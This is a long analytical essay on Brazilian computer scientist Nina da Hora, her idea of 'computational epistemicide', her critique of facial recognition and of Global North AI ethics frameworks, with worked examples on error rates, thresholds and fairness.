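# Nina da Hora on anti-racist hacking and decolonial AI ethics

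## Who Nina da Hora is and what "anti-racist hacker" means

Nina da Hora is a Brazilian computer scientist who researches the ethics of computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Da Hora founded and directs Instituto da Hora, a research centre for digital rights, and goes by *hacker antirracista*, "anti-racist hacker". Da Hora's central argument is that most people working on AI ethics try to repair systems whose basic operations they should question first. The argument draws on Black Brazilian thinkers and on decolonial thought, which holds that colonial rankings of people and knowledge outlived colonial rule and should be undone.

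### Training, teaching and current posts

Da Hora earned a first degree in computer science at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), and much of da Hora's early public work was teaching. In 2016, da Hora coordinated PyLadies, a project that taught women to program, according to *Ana Carolina da Hora*, a profile published under da Hora's given name by Museu do Amanhã, a science museum in Rio. Da Hora also created the YouTube channel Computação da Hora, which explains computational thinking in everyday language, and the podcast Ogunhê, which uses interviews to link Brazil with Africa and tell the stories of African scientists. In B9's *Diversidade e tecnologia*, the podcast hosts introduced da Hora by citing digital literacy projects for young people from public schools and from the *periferias*, the poor outskirts of Brazilian cities.

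Da Hora's research began with a master's at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), studying biases in facial recognition and ways of reducing them under the computer scientist Sandra Avila, according to *Nina da Hora*, a first-person entry in A+ Alliance's directory. Da Hora also co-wrote a chapter titled "Mitigating Bias in Machine Learning". Bias mitigation is technical work to reduce differences in a system's errors between groups, and da Hora's later papers treat it as insufficient.

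Profiles of da Hora go out of date quickly. The best guide to da Hora's current posts is the author's note in *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga* (da Hora, 2026), a January 2026 essay on what computers keep and discard when they process pictures. By then da Hora had completed the master's in artificial intelligence and was taking a second, in science and technology policy, at Unicamp. Da Hora was also directing the institute, writing a column for MIT Technology Review Brasil and sitting on an advisory council to the Brazilian presidency. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a June 2026 paper for the computing conference FAccT, still lists Unicamp and the institute as affiliations. The museum's older profile also lists a research post at Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank, and a column for Gizmodo, neither of which appears in the January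 2026 note.

Instituto da Hora does research and runs courses, and da Hora describes its purpose as promoting digital rights alongside Black and Indigenous communities. For *Tecnologia é sobre pessoas*, Xavier (2025) interviewed course participants there and at PretaLab, another anti-racist technology initiative, to find out how the two organisations widen the debate about racism and technology. Da Hora has also worked on policy for some years. In *TIC, Governança da Internet, Gênero, Raça e Diversidade*, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) thanks da Hora as a member of the editorial council that helped start the series.

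### Decolonial thought, the Global North and South, and algorithmic racism

Decolonial thought distinguishes colonial rule, which ended in most of Latin America in the nineteenth century, from the habits of ranking it left behind, which Latin American theorists call *coloniality*. They call it coloniality of knowledge when people treat one region's way of knowing as knowledge in general. Da Hora applies the idea to software in "Contra a métrica do mundo" ("Against the metric of the world"), an essay in *Futuros possíveis* (2025), SSIR Brasil magazine's special issue on AI. Da Hora argues that the machine-learning tools Brazilians import carry assumptions along with the mathematics: that a person is a bundle of independent features, that success is a function of individual traits, and that economic productivity measures human worth. By this argument, a Brazilian bank that scores applicants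 with such a tool adopts those assumptions, whether or not anyone there would defend them.

The *Global North* means the richer countries where companies build most AI and scholars write most AI ethics. The *Global South* means the poorer countries, most of them former colonies. Australia belongs to the North because the terms refer to wealth and power, not latitude. The terms are also rough, since Brazil has large banks, research universities and a software industry, and a São Paulo bank that scores the residents of a periferia has much the same relationship to them as a foreign firm would. In her 2025 essay, da Hora traces the dominant tools more precisely to computer science departments at elite universities in the United States and to the laboratories of large corporations.

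Brazil did not abolish slavery until 1888. Around the turn of the century, the physician Raimundo Nina Rodrigues, a eugenicist and the founder of Brazilian criminal anthropology, blamed the country's underdevelopment on Black labour, and governments used his theory to encourage white immigration from Europe. Brazil had no segregation laws like those in the United States, and it developed an official story of racial harmony that made discrimination harder to name. People were still classified by colour. Da Hora lists the categories *branco* (white), *pardo* (brown or mixed), *preto* (black) and *caboclo* (of mixed Indigenous and European descent), which she says turned varied lives into a rigid hierarchy. Black organisations fought the story of harmony for decades, and their campaigns led to the 2012 law that set up social and racial quotas in federal universities.

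*Algorithmic racism* is the reproduction of racial hierarchy through automated systems, whether or not race is a variable in them. In an example from SSIR Brasil, a credit model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. Brazilian cities are segregated, so the postcode carries information about race, and the model can give Black applicants lower scores without any record of their colour. A better-known case comes from the United States, where the scholar Safiya Noble has written, in *Algorithms of Oppression* and elsewhere, about what search engines return for Black women and girls. *A emergência do ativismo digital antirracista no Brasil* (2022) recounts that this work started when Noble wanted to check what a group of preteen girls would find online, typed "black girls" into Google and got a page full of pornography.

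The term "algorithmic racism" was already common in Brazil by 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil*, published that year by IRIS, a research institute on internet and society. Journalists and academics there had recorded harm from facial recognition in public places, from the moderation of posts and advertisements, and in the conditions of platform workers. But the term is broad. Groups can fare differently under a system for many reasons, so anyone who calls the result algorithmic racism needs to explain how an older exclusion led to it. That explanation is fairly short for postcodes and credit, but longer and easier to dispute for a search ranking.

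### What da Hora means by the label

The biographies use *hacker antirracista* without defining it. *Nina Da Hora*, an early profile from Stanford's centre for the study of race and ethnicity (CCSRE), puts it beside "scientist under construction", da Hora's own description at the time. Museu do Amanhã adds that the anti-racist hacker is dedicated to creating decolonial technologies, but doesn't explain how. The author's note of January 2026 comes closer to a definition, opening a short account of da Hora's research with the label and adding, a few lines later, "Disputando, por dentro, os sentidos da computação" (contesting, from within, the meanings of computing).

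Da Hora's fullest statement on hacking, in the SSIR Brasil essay, describes other people in computing with whom da Hora works and conspires. They refuse to treat technological authoritarianism as inevitable, and they "hackeiam não apenas sistemas, mas imaginários" (hack not only systems but imaginaries). An imaginary here is a shared picture of what a technology is for and whom it serves. These people take it as settled that a different AI is possible and ask how to build it and for whom. They see no conflict between mathematical elegance and social justice. Da Hora thinks the work is feasible because code is text that people can rewrite and architectures are choices that people can make again. The stated aim is to free computing from its colonial and eugenic past, not to destroy computing.

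In the 2026 conference paper, da Hora argues that one reason to do this work inside the field is that only people who understand how engineers design a facial recognition system can see that many of its settings are decisions rather than technical necessities. One such setting is the threshold, the similarity score above which the system treats two faces as the same person. Whoever sets it also decides how many innocent people the system will flag and how many genuine matches it will miss.

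That "only" is too strong. Sociologists, lawyers and journalists have exposed many such choices from outside, and da Hora acknowledges in the same paper's conclusion that sociological, legal and philosophical approaches each reveal a different part of the problem and depend on one another. A weaker claim is defensible and is enough for the argument. Someone with technical training can point to the line of code or the parameter that contains a political choice and say what would happen if it were different.

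An anti-racist hacker, in da Hora's sense, is someone who contests racism in computing from a technical position inside the field. Both parts of this definition come from da Hora's own words, but extending it to teaching and advisory work is an inference from what da Hora does. Da Hora's texts do not describe the YouTube lessons, the podcast or the institute's courses as hacking. These activities still fit the term because they give technical knowledge to people whom automated systems classify and who seldom design those systems. It is also a safe inference that da Hora is among the people the 2025 essay praises.

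In Brazil, the term "anti-racist" is also used for other digital activism. Santos (2022) wrote about the emergence of anti-racist digital activism in *Tem gente que nem entende o que a gente está fazendo, ainda* ("There are people who don't even understand what we're doing yet"), for a master's degree in systems engineering.

### Other senses of "hacker"

Da Hora's anti-racist hacking relies on rewriting, teaching and argument, mostly by people who have a right to be where they are. It doesn't require breaking into computers, which is what most people think hackers do. Break-ins can also serve anti-racist ends, as when a hacker deleted white supremacist websites live on stage in December 2025.

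The word "hacker" has no fixed meaning among hackers. In *Múltiplas ontologias do ser hacker*, Pinheiro studied CryptoRave, a Brazilian event on privacy and cryptography, where several ways of being a hacker coexist and compete. In some circles, the dominant image is of a young person with technical and scientific knowledge who programs, builds, and enjoys altering electronic devices for personal satisfaction. Da Hora has the same skills but uses them for a collective purpose. Pinheiro's account suggests that she is taking a position in a dispute Brazilian hackers were already having, more than redefining the word on her own.

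Deivison Faustino and Walter Lippold are much closer to da Hora, who cites them with approval. They write about *digital colonialism*, which da Hora summarises as domination through data extraction and surveillance that maintains racial hierarchies under the appearance of innovation. The label "hacker-Fanonian" joins hacking to Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who analysed colonial racism. An interview in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 6* (2026) gives some of the background. When Gilberto Gil was culture minister, a federal programme called Pontos de Cultura (Culture Points) funded studios for grassroots movements. The studios ran on free software, which anyone may study and modify, and free-software activists taught young people from hip-hop to record and edit with it. A hacker in Grupo Kilombagem, a political organisation, argued that everyone should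 learn to program. The interviewee came to agree but never quite mastered programming, and later, at university, found in Fanon a way to think about capitalism and racism together.

That speaker came to technology from political organising and then to Fanon. Da Hora went the other way, starting in computer science, with training in how to optimise and abstract, and then moving towards Black Brazilian thought. This probably explains why da Hora tends to look for domination in the choice of a dataset or the formula used to measure a model's errors, while digital colonialism is a claim about the same domination across economies and whole populations. The two claims are compatible, and the 2025 essay uses both.

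### Working inside companies and the state

Contesting computing from within means joining institutions, and two of da Hora's appointments test how far that can go.

During the 2022 elections, da Hora served on the transparency commission of the Superior Electoral Court, the body that runs Brazilian elections. According to Museu do Amanhã, the work was to assess the security and transparency of the electoral process and to bring the subject closer to the people with a stake in it. President Jair Bolsonaro was attacking the electronic voting machines at the time, so commission members were examining a state system and, if it proved sound, helping to defend it. That may seem an odd job for a hacker, and it is slightly in tension with a warning in da Hora's 2025 essay that transparency can serve to legitimise a system when nobody questions the ideas behind it.

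The warning has little force here, and the commission fits da Hora's stance fairly well. She objects to systems that sort people, predict their behaviour and hand out opportunities accordingly, whereas a voting machine counts every vote alike. Outside scrutiny of the machine protects a right that Black and poor Brazilians hold on the same terms as everyone else, and checking a system's security is close to what hackers have always done.

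Da Hora's role at TikTok is harder to reconcile with da Hora's criticism of platforms. Da Hora joined the company's safety advisory council in Brazil and, according to Stanford CCSRE, took part in discussions of content policies, safety strategies and product launches. In the A+ Alliance entry, da Hora mentions the seat one sentence after committing to reduce the harm done by Silicon Valley's technology conglomerates. The tension remains even though TikTok's parent company is Chinese, because da Hora criticizes platforms in general. The criticism covers matters on which a safety council advises: feeds that companies tune for engagement, nudity filters that may treat Black bodies more strictly, and corporate decisions about what to show and hide, which da Hora describes as rarely transparent.

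An adviser in this seat can hear about a policy or product before the public does and object while it is still easy to change. But advisers do not make the decisions, and a company that ignores their advice can still cite their involvement. Da Hora describes a similar danger in facial recognition, where institutions that can call their systems less biased gain a justification for spreading them further. Applying that point to TikTok is an inference, but a small one.

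The closest da Hora comes to a reply is the phrase about contesting the meanings of computing from within. In the abstract of the same 2026 essay, da Hora describes writing from inside a technical and institutional system while staying loyal to projects of collective emancipation that do not fit the system's metrics. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a critic must stay outside, but it gives no rule for when to leave, and da Hora offers it as a general position without mentioning TikTok. The profiles list the topics discussed but no policy that changed because of da Hora's advice, so it is unclear whether the seat changed the platform or mainly improved its reputation. Da Hora's time in the seat may also have ended. The undated A+ Alliance entry lists da Hora as an active member, while the author's note of January 2026 mentions advisory work for government but not TikTok.

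Da Hora has joined a campaign to end police use of facial recognition in public security. This is one technology where da Hora does not try to improve matters from inside the institution that uses it.

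## The idea of computational epistemicide and its Black Brazilian sources

Da Hora opposes police facial recognition, whatever its error rate, on the grounds that it causes what da Hora calls *computational epistemicide* even when it works as designed. Epistemicide is the destruction of a people's knowledge, or of their standing as people who know. In the computational kind, this happens through technical choices, such as which datasets, metrics, architectures and thresholds to use. Da Hora built the idea on the work of four scholars, three of them Black Brazilian women.

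### From colonial conquest to a theory of race

In *Epistemicídio, Identidade e Educação*, Nectoux credits the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos with popularising the word "epistemicide". In the 1990s, Sousa Santos argued that European expansion killed peoples and their ways of knowing together. Colonisers eliminated strange peoples because they had strange knowledge, and eliminated that knowledge because strange peoples lived by it. The philosopher Sueli Carneiro (2005) quotes the passage in *A Construção do Outro como Não-Ser como fundamento do Ser* ("The construction of the Other as Non-Being as the foundation of Being"), along with his claim that epistemicide was far more widespread than genocide. He argued that it happened wherever someone wanted to subordinate or outlaw groups that might obstruct capitalist expansion or, for much of the twentieth century, communist expansion.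 The victims included workers, women and minorities inside Europe.

Carneiro, who co-founded the Black women's organisation Geledés, shifted the concept's focus from knowledge to the people who hold it. She argues that disqualifying what a people knows also disqualifies them as people capable of knowing. She therefore looks for epistemicide in schools. Jesuits ran public education in the colony from 1549 to 1759 and excluded Black children. In the twentieth century, schooling rose for both Black and white Brazilians, but the gap between them stayed about the same from one generation to the next. One of her examples is José Correia Leite, who later edited a Black newspaper. He got into a free Masonic school, but it closed. He then got into a monastery's literacy class for newsboys, though he had never been one. He recalled that he never learned enough to say he could read and write.

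Carneiro uses "non-being" (*não-ser*) to describe the status a dominant group imposes on others. The group presents itself as fully human by denying them the traits it claims, such as self-control, culture and civilisation. She finds this in Kant and Hegel, and in the Brazilian eugenicist Nina Rodrigues. Rodrigues held that Black peoples could not create a civilisation. Ancient Egypt contradicted this, so he classed the Egyptians as a branch of the white race. No evidence could refute his theory because he also defined the racial categories. Da Hora later wrote something similar about datasets.

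In *Epistemologia insubmissa feminista negra decolonial*, the sociologist Angela Figueiredo (2020) argues that Western theories of knowledge protected the myth of neutrality by hiding who was speaking. In her Black decolonial feminism, the people whom academics used to study do the research themselves, with shared experience as evidence. Figueiredo (2025) writes in *Unsubmissive Epistemology*, "Speaking with has replaced speaking about." Da Hora can apply this argument to any list of categories or measure of success by asking who chose it and from what position. She often begins by stating her own position as a computer scientist, which looks like the same practice of making the speaker's position explicit.

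Denise Ferreira da Silva goes furthest, rejecting in *Toward a Global Idea of Race* the view that race works only by shutting people out. She argues from the United States and Brazil that racial knowledge helped to produce the modern world. European philosophers described their own kind of person as self-aware and self-determined. They described racial others as "affectable", meaning determined by outside forces, according to the summary in *Transparent “I” and affectable others*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Denise Ferreira da Silva* (2020) adds that this is a political and legal programme as well as a way of talking. In the SSIR Brasil essay, da Hora draws the conclusion for computing that race is the system's "gramática fundacional" (founding grammar) rather than an error in it. If so, deleting biased records would not make a classifier neutral.

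### What error statistics leave out

Much of machine learning follows a rule that da Hora writes out in the SSIR Brasil essay. Developers supply *n* examples, each pairing a description *x* with a supposedly correct answer *y*, and a loss function *L* that penalises wrong guesses. The computer then searches a set *H* of possible models for the one with the smallest average loss:

*h\** = the *h* in *H* that minimises (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

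An error rate comes from the same kind of comparison, made on new examples. It shows how often the model's output differs from *y*, but not whether *y* is true, who wrote it down or what they left out.

Da Hora's example is crime data. Police records depend on where commanders send patrols, whom officers stop, and whom they arrest instead of warning. Da Hora argues that a model that predicts reoffending with 95% accuracy therefore reproduces those habits with 95% fidelity, and that better accuracy makes the injustice more efficient. However, 95% accuracy does not imply 95% fidelity. If only 5% of people in the records reoffended, a model could score 95% by predicting that nobody would. Da Hora is still right that the recorded outcomes, *y*, reflect police decisions.

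Statisticians call this problem label bias. The term alone doesn't explain why the gap between record and reality keeps hurting the same people, or why their corrections are disregarded. Carneiro's explanation is that institutions had already ruled these people out as sources of knowledge. A resident who says that officers stop everyone on her street is offering evidence about *y*, but the dataset has no place for it and the developers are unlikely to ask her. In da Hora's view, Black Brazilian thought adds this explanation to a table of error rates.

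Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the statistical work on regression, correlation and discriminant analysis, were committed eugenicists, and da Hora also argues that their purpose survives in today's urge to classify and predict people. This argument is less persuasive, because economists use regression to measure racial pay gaps, and so a method's origin does not determine how it is used. The history does show that ranking people was one of the intended uses from early on.

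### The four layers

In the same essay, published in September 2025, da Hora divides computational epistemicide into four layers. An invented case shows how they build on one another. A seamstress in a periferia applies for a loan. She has never borrowed from a bank, but she has paid into a savings pool with her neighbours for ten years without missing a payment.

The first layer, data and ontology, concerns who decides what to collect and in which categories. The bank's form has no field for savings pools, so her ten years of payments do not exist as data. Da Hora argues that such absences are sometimes deliberate. The second layer is modelling and representation, in which developers turn the applicant into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector includes formal schooling, postcode and credit history but omits networks of solidarity. Da Hora calls this an act of epistemic violence.

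The third layer, metrics and optimisation, determines what counts as an error. The bank notices when a borrower defaults. If it turns the seamstress away, it never learns that she would have repaid, so the model can keep making this mistake and still look accurate. The last layer, governance and infrastructure, covers who stores the data, who has access and who profits. The bank holds her file, and the neighbours who know she is reliable cannot add to it.

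The obvious way to repair the first two layers is to add a field for savings pools. This would help the seamstress, but it would also let the bank see an arrangement that her neighbours had kept among themselves. Including more of what people know can mean collecting more data about them. Da Hora avoids this trade-off by claiming a right not to be computed at all.

Some of the essay's technical examples are weaker. Da Hora objects that computers treat people as interchangeable by processing them in batches. But developers use batches to save time, and in ordinary use a model gives the seamstress the same score whether it processes her application alone or with a thousand others.

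### Three kinds of image

The January 2026 essay in *Arcos Design* applies the idea to images. Da Hora argues that compressing an image also compresses knowledge, because differences that don't affect the objective function disappear from the world the system recognises. Da Hora distinguishes three kinds of image by what people do with them.

*Training images* are the examples a model learns from. Developers scrape them from the internet or take them from institutional archives and surveillance systems, and workers label them. The sample then stands for what is normal. Seemingly minor decisions about what to crop, balance or discard determine which faces the system will treat as rare or difficult.

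*Operational images* are made to trigger actions, and hardly anyone looks at them. The filmmaker Harun Farocki introduced the category for pictures that guide missiles and control production lines. Da Hora extends it to the frames that determine whom a street camera follows, which boat inspectors check and whom guards stop at a border.

*Platform images* are the selfies, memes and protest videos that companies filter and rank. A company may rank footage of police violence lower for the sake of users' well-being while other forms of symbolic violence circulate freely. The three kinds overlap, since a protester's photograph can start on a platform, end up in a training set and later be used as the query in a police search. Synthetic faces that illustrate social "types" can also feed back into new datasets and bring their stereotypes with them.

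In this essay, da Hora uses the term "computational epistemicide" when the loss falls repeatedly on certain people, places and experiences. Researchers could test this claim about how the loss is distributed by checking whom it affects. Da Hora made a stronger claim five months later.

### How facial recognition turns a face into a decision

In the 2026 FAccT paper, da Hora argues that facial recognition would do epistemic violence even if its errors affected everyone equally, because the harm comes from the method itself. Da Hora makes this argument by tracing a face through the software, starting from a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values.

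| Step | What the software keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The region that contains the face | Body, gestures, surroundings, other people |
| Landmarks | The coordinates of five points on the face | Small movements, changes over time, what an expression means in its setting |
| Alignment | A face in a standard position, 12,544 pixels | The original pose and angle |
| Embedding | 512 numbers | Whatever does not help to tell people apart |
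| Comparison | One similarity score | Where and how the two faces differ |
| Threshold | Match or no match | How close the score was to the cut-off |

A neural network learns to convert a face into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. FaceNet, one system that da Hora cites, trains on sets of three photographs, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network so that the embeddings of the two matching photographs are closer to each other than either is to the third, by a margin that the designers set. ArcFace, a newer system, applies the margin to angles instead of distances. Da Hora concludes from such choices that similarity is "stipulated" rather than discovered. This is only partly right, because although designers choose the measure, they can test it on photographs of people whose identity they know, and some measures do much better than others.

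Da Hora gives the compression from aligned face to embedding as about 4,000 to 1, but the paper's own figures give a much lower ratio. The aligned face has 12,544 pixels and the embedding has 512 values, a ratio of 24.5 to 1, or 73.5 to 1 if each pixel counts as three colour values. The larger figure fits the whole frame, since 2 million pixels divided by 512 is about 3,900. Most of that reduction happens before the embedding begins, when cutting out the street and resizing the face shrinks the image by about 160 to 1. These ratios also don't measure lost meaning, since a passport number is much shorter than an embedding and still identifies one person.

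Alignment matters more to da Hora's argument than the ratio does. It produces what da Hora calls the *canonical face*, a template that determines which differences count as information and which count as distortion. The template is a standard geometry that every face must fit before the system can compare it, not an average white face. Da Hora likens it to the "normal brain" of medical scanning, which, as the anthropologist Joseph Dumit showed, researchers construct and then present as a description.

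Da Hora cites tests by NIST, the US standards institute, as evidence that the template suits some people worse than others. The tests found more false matches for women of African descent than for Eastern European men, but they don't establish the cause. Alignment may contribute, but so may a shortage of Black women in the training photographs, which engineers could address.

Suppose the system compares a man in the surveillance frame with a photograph on file and gets a similarity score of 0.62, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. The system would classify the same two images as a match if the threshold were 0.60, but as different people if it were 0.65.

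Suppose one stranger in 100,000 would score above 0.60 against the man in the frame, and one in a million would score above 0.65. A search through a million strangers' photographs would produce about ten false matches with the threshold at 0.60 and about one at 0.65, though the higher threshold would also miss more genuine matches. Da Hora is right that choosing a threshold also means choosing who will bear the errors.

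### The Frankenstein comparison

The paper's title refers to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Da Hora focuses on Victor Frankenstein's method of taking bodies apart, stitching the pieces together and treating the result as a legitimate representation of life, rather than on the familiar warning about inventions that escape control. In da Hora's analogy, the creator is the institutional pipeline, the creature is the embedding, and the person who suffers is the one whose face supplied the parts.

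Da Hora applies the same scheme to PredPol, a predictive policing system. The raw material is a neighbourhood's history of reported crime. The software breaks it into features of time and place, then assembles a risk score for each square on a map. Police send patrols according to the score, and residents live with the result, which they never agreed to and cannot contest.

The comparison exposes that gap well, since the pipeline has no step at which a person can object to the number that represents them. But it is misleading about destruction, because a face survives being photographed. If computational epistemicide destroys anything here, it destroys the authority of the living face, and da Hora's replies to objections depend on this reading.

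### Three objections

If turning something into numbers is violent, then a thermometer is violent too. Da Hora accepts that this would be absurd, but replies that standardising faces is different because people have long treated some faces as normal and others as deviations, no one can standardise a face from outside that history, and the pipeline offers no way to contest the result. This reply distinguishes faces from temperatures, but it doesn't explain why unlocking a phone with one's face does little harm. A woman who does this goes through much the same alignment, embedding and comparison, within the same racial history. If the phone rejects her, she comes to little harm because she chose the system and can type a code instead. A police or welfare system is worse because people are subjected to it without a choice and cannot appeal. Da Hora mentions both problems, but they are facts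 about institutions, so the reply does not show that the representational method is harmful in itself.

Another objection is that surveillance makes Black people more visible, which seems to be the opposite of erasing them. Da Hora's reply succeeds because epistemicide, in Carneiro's sense, means losing the power to define the terms on which others know you, not becoming invisible. Nina Rodrigues studied Black Brazilians closely while denying that they could produce a culture of their own. A camera network can likewise film a neighbourhood all day without giving residents any say in what the footage means.

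Da Hora also accepts that people still recognise one another in the street, whatever the software does. She limits the claim to institutions that treat the embedding as the authoritative version of a person and rank human recognition below it. This limit makes the claim believable, but less sweeping than the paper's phrase "destroying the face". How far an institution defers to the score depends on its rules, so someone would have to examine each system to find out. An institution keeps human recognition if a guard must look at the traveller and may overrule the machine, but gives it up if it closes a benefit claim automatically.

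An engineer could accept all of this and still prefer a plainer description, "lossy compression with unequal errors". But suppose developers make the errors equal and officials still believe the score over the person in front of them. The engineer's phrase would then describe only a loss of information, which is harmless in a holiday photo. "Epistemicide" would still describe the person's loss of standing, and Carneiro's work gives some idea of whom officials will be least inclined to believe. Anyone who wants to measure a disparity or find the step that produces it, however, needs the engineer's vocabulary. "Epistemicide" also suits some systems better than others. A bank that ignores the savings pool discards something the neighbours know. With an embedded face, it is harder to say what knowledge anyone has lost, so the charge of epistemicide depends almost entirely on whom the institution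 believes.

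## The case against AI ethics frameworks made in the Global North

Da Hora makes two claims against mainstream AI ethics, and they require different evidence. The geographic claim is that people in the Global North write ethical principles and present them as universal, but overlook conditions in Brazil and the rest of Latin America. The structural claim is that people working on AI ethics improve systems without asking whether anyone should use them. Either claim can be true without the other, since a Brazilian ministry could write principles based on the assumption that facial recognition will be used, and a European court could ban it.

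### The geographic claim

Da Hora's clearest statements about geography concern software. The imported "frameworks" that da Hora criticises in the SSIR Brasil essay are machine-learning tools, not codes of ethics. Da Hora then attacks a growing industry of "ethical AI" and "algorithmic justice", but does not say where it is based. The FAccT paper also criticises "ethical AI" in general.

Da Hora's 2022 column for MIT Technology Review Brasil, "Ética em IA: a pergunta que não estamos fazendo" ("AI ethics: the question we are not asking"), comes closer to making this case. According to a summary in *Questões éticas em IA e PLN* (Nunes, Soares and Ferro, 2023), a Brazilian textbook chapter on the ethics of AI and language technology, the column argues that the global search for AI ethics often tries to keep the technologies that are causing problems, and so does little to investigate what the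 affected people go through. This criticism applies to anyone who starts from the technology, wherever they live. The view that Northern principles pass for universal ones is therefore a fair inference from the column and the essay together.

Independent work supports this case. In a 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found African and South American countries represented only through international organisations. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, himself a European, concedes a related point in a text published by Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024). He writes that AI principles are abstract, and that the people who write them leave those who receive them to connect them to particular settings.

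The principles themselves are hard to object to. Nunes and colleagues find five groups of them in documents from the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union: fairness, transparency, technical robustness, privacy and accountability. They also give an example of Brazilians applying such ideas. ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, used cameras to guess passengers' emotions, sex and age, partly for advertising. A consumer institute sued under Brazilian law because nobody had asked the passengers for consent.

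Problems appear when someone has to decide what a principle requires. Fairness is one example, though da Hora does not use it. An audit that compares Black and white faces, as many in the United States do, has no obvious category for people who call themselves *pardo*, about 45% of Brazilians in the 2022 census. Counting them as white could hide a disparity, and leaving them out would ignore nearly half the country. Da Hora's own example is consent, which means little if refusing means losing an essential service. But this is equally true for a welfare claimant in Detroit, so the example is an objection to consent rules everywhere and adds little to the argument about where frameworks are made.

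UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is a counterexample to the claim that these frameworks are made in the Global North. All 193 member states, including Brazil, adopted it in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. A South African philosopher, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, chaired the expert group that drafted it. Da Hora could rightly answer that a diplomat's vote gives residents of a periferia no say, but that objection concerns class and race within Brazil rather than the divide between North and South.

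Da Hora's sources also come from both sides of that division. The refusal da Hora recommends draws on Black Brazilian thought and on two scholars who work in North America, Ruha Benjamin and Kim TallBear. Simone Browne, whose history of surveillance da Hora has cited since 2021, teaches in Texas. Other Brazilians in the same issue of SSIR Brasil want to build more. Daniella Castro and Gabriella Seiler present the country's diversity as an advantage in building more robust AI. Ronaldo Lemos and João Victor Archegas complain that Brazil's debate on regulation concentrates on containing risk and lacks a vision for development.

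The geographic claim is therefore strongest as a point about who writes the rules and whose circumstances they consider. It is not evidence that Northern scholars are wrong or that Brazilians agree with da Hora.

### The structural claim

The FAccT paper contains the fullest version of the structural claim. Da Hora argues from five premises:

1. AI ethics treats the harms of facial recognition as faulty execution, such as narrow datasets, badly set thresholds or poor documentation.
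2. It presumes that recognising faces is a legitimate task.
3. Equal error rates would leave the task unchanged.
4. The standards that a face must meet inherit a racial history.
5. Improvement helps institutions justify wider use.

Da Hora concludes that ethical work must include refusing embeddings as a basis for rights and access.

The premise about faulty execution fits the tools that da Hora cites. Datasheets record how people made a dataset, and model cards report how a model performs for different groups. But model cards also have a section for out-of-scope uses, where developers can warn people against using the model for a task at all. Da Hora also cites a 2019 paper in which Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned fairness researchers that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. They presented it at an earlier edition of the conference where da Hora's paper appeared,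 so part of this criticism comes from within the field.

Da Hora's 2025 essay adds a mathematical complaint, that technical definitions of fairness are often incompatible. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whom da Hora cites, proved a version of this for scores that predict reoffending:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of a group who reoffend according to the records, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag. Suppose *v* and *m* are the same for two groups, but *p* is 50% in the first and 20% in the second. The first factor is then 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The formula does not determine which inequality to accept or whether to use a score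 at all, so someone has to decide. Da Hora is right about this, and the proof comes from a fairness researcher.

Much technical work in AI ethics does take the task for granted, but some work in the field questions it. ARTICLE 19 (2023), a freedom-of-expression organisation founded in London, argues in a Portuguese-language report that the availability of a biometric technology does not automatically justify using it. In its recommendation, UNESCO opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Unlike da Hora, neither organisation objects to every facial embedding, but both ask whether a task is legitimate before asking how well a system performs it.

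Defenders of the task point to missing children, violent suspects and terrorist attacks. Da Hora accepts that these cases are real but says they are used to justify permanent infrastructure that scans whole populations, most of whom are neither missing nor suspected. This is a good argument against cameras that run all day, but it is less effective against a single search for one missing child if a judge has approved the search and police must delete the results.

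### Equal accuracy and unequal harm

Even when a system has the same error rate for two groups, it can make more errors about one of them. In an invented example, two groups of the same size live in a city where police cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Nobody in either group is on the list, and the false-match rate is 1 in 10,000 for both. Police put more cameras in the second group's neighbourhoods, so the cameras scan the first group 100,000 times and the second 500,000 times.

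| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| False-match rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected false alerts | 10 | 50 |

The system passes a test of equal accuracy, yet the second group receives five times as many false alerts. A better model, with a false-alert rate of 1 in 100,000, would reduce the expected false alerts to 1 and 5, sparing 54 people a possible police stop, but the ratio would stay at five to one. To equalise the alerts at 10 each through accuracy alone, engineers would have to make the system five times as accurate for the second group as for the first.

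An easier remedy is for the police to scan both groups equally often, or stop scanning. The example therefore supports limits on deployment more directly than it supports da Hora's claim that embeddings are wrong in themselves, because moving the cameras would close the gap without changing the embeddings. To support that claim, da Hora needs a harm that would remain even if there were no false alerts. A perfect system would still let police record people's locations from 500,000 correct scans. That is a serious harm, but it also depends on what the police are allowed to collect and keep.

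### Racial history and wider use

Da Hora's argument that the software inherits a racial standard goes beyond the canonical face. Because the software compares individual embeddings, she argues, institutions no longer need racial categories to sort people. They can exercise power one face at a time and still produce the old hierarchy, since historical conditions shaped the space in which the software measures similarity. In her thesis in *Ética em IA* (da Hora, 2021), she gives some of this history, following Browne in arguing that surveillance was essential to transatlantic slavery, which created a constant demand for ways to track Black people as property.

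Browne's history explains well why police might scan the second group more often, but it explains much less about the geometry of an embedding. If da Hora means that racial history will keep producing unequal errors, engineers could test the claim by trying to remove them. But the paper suggests that the standard would remain racial even with equal errors, and no error rate could refute that version of the premise. It would depend instead on Ferreira da Silva's philosophical account of race, which many engineers will not share.

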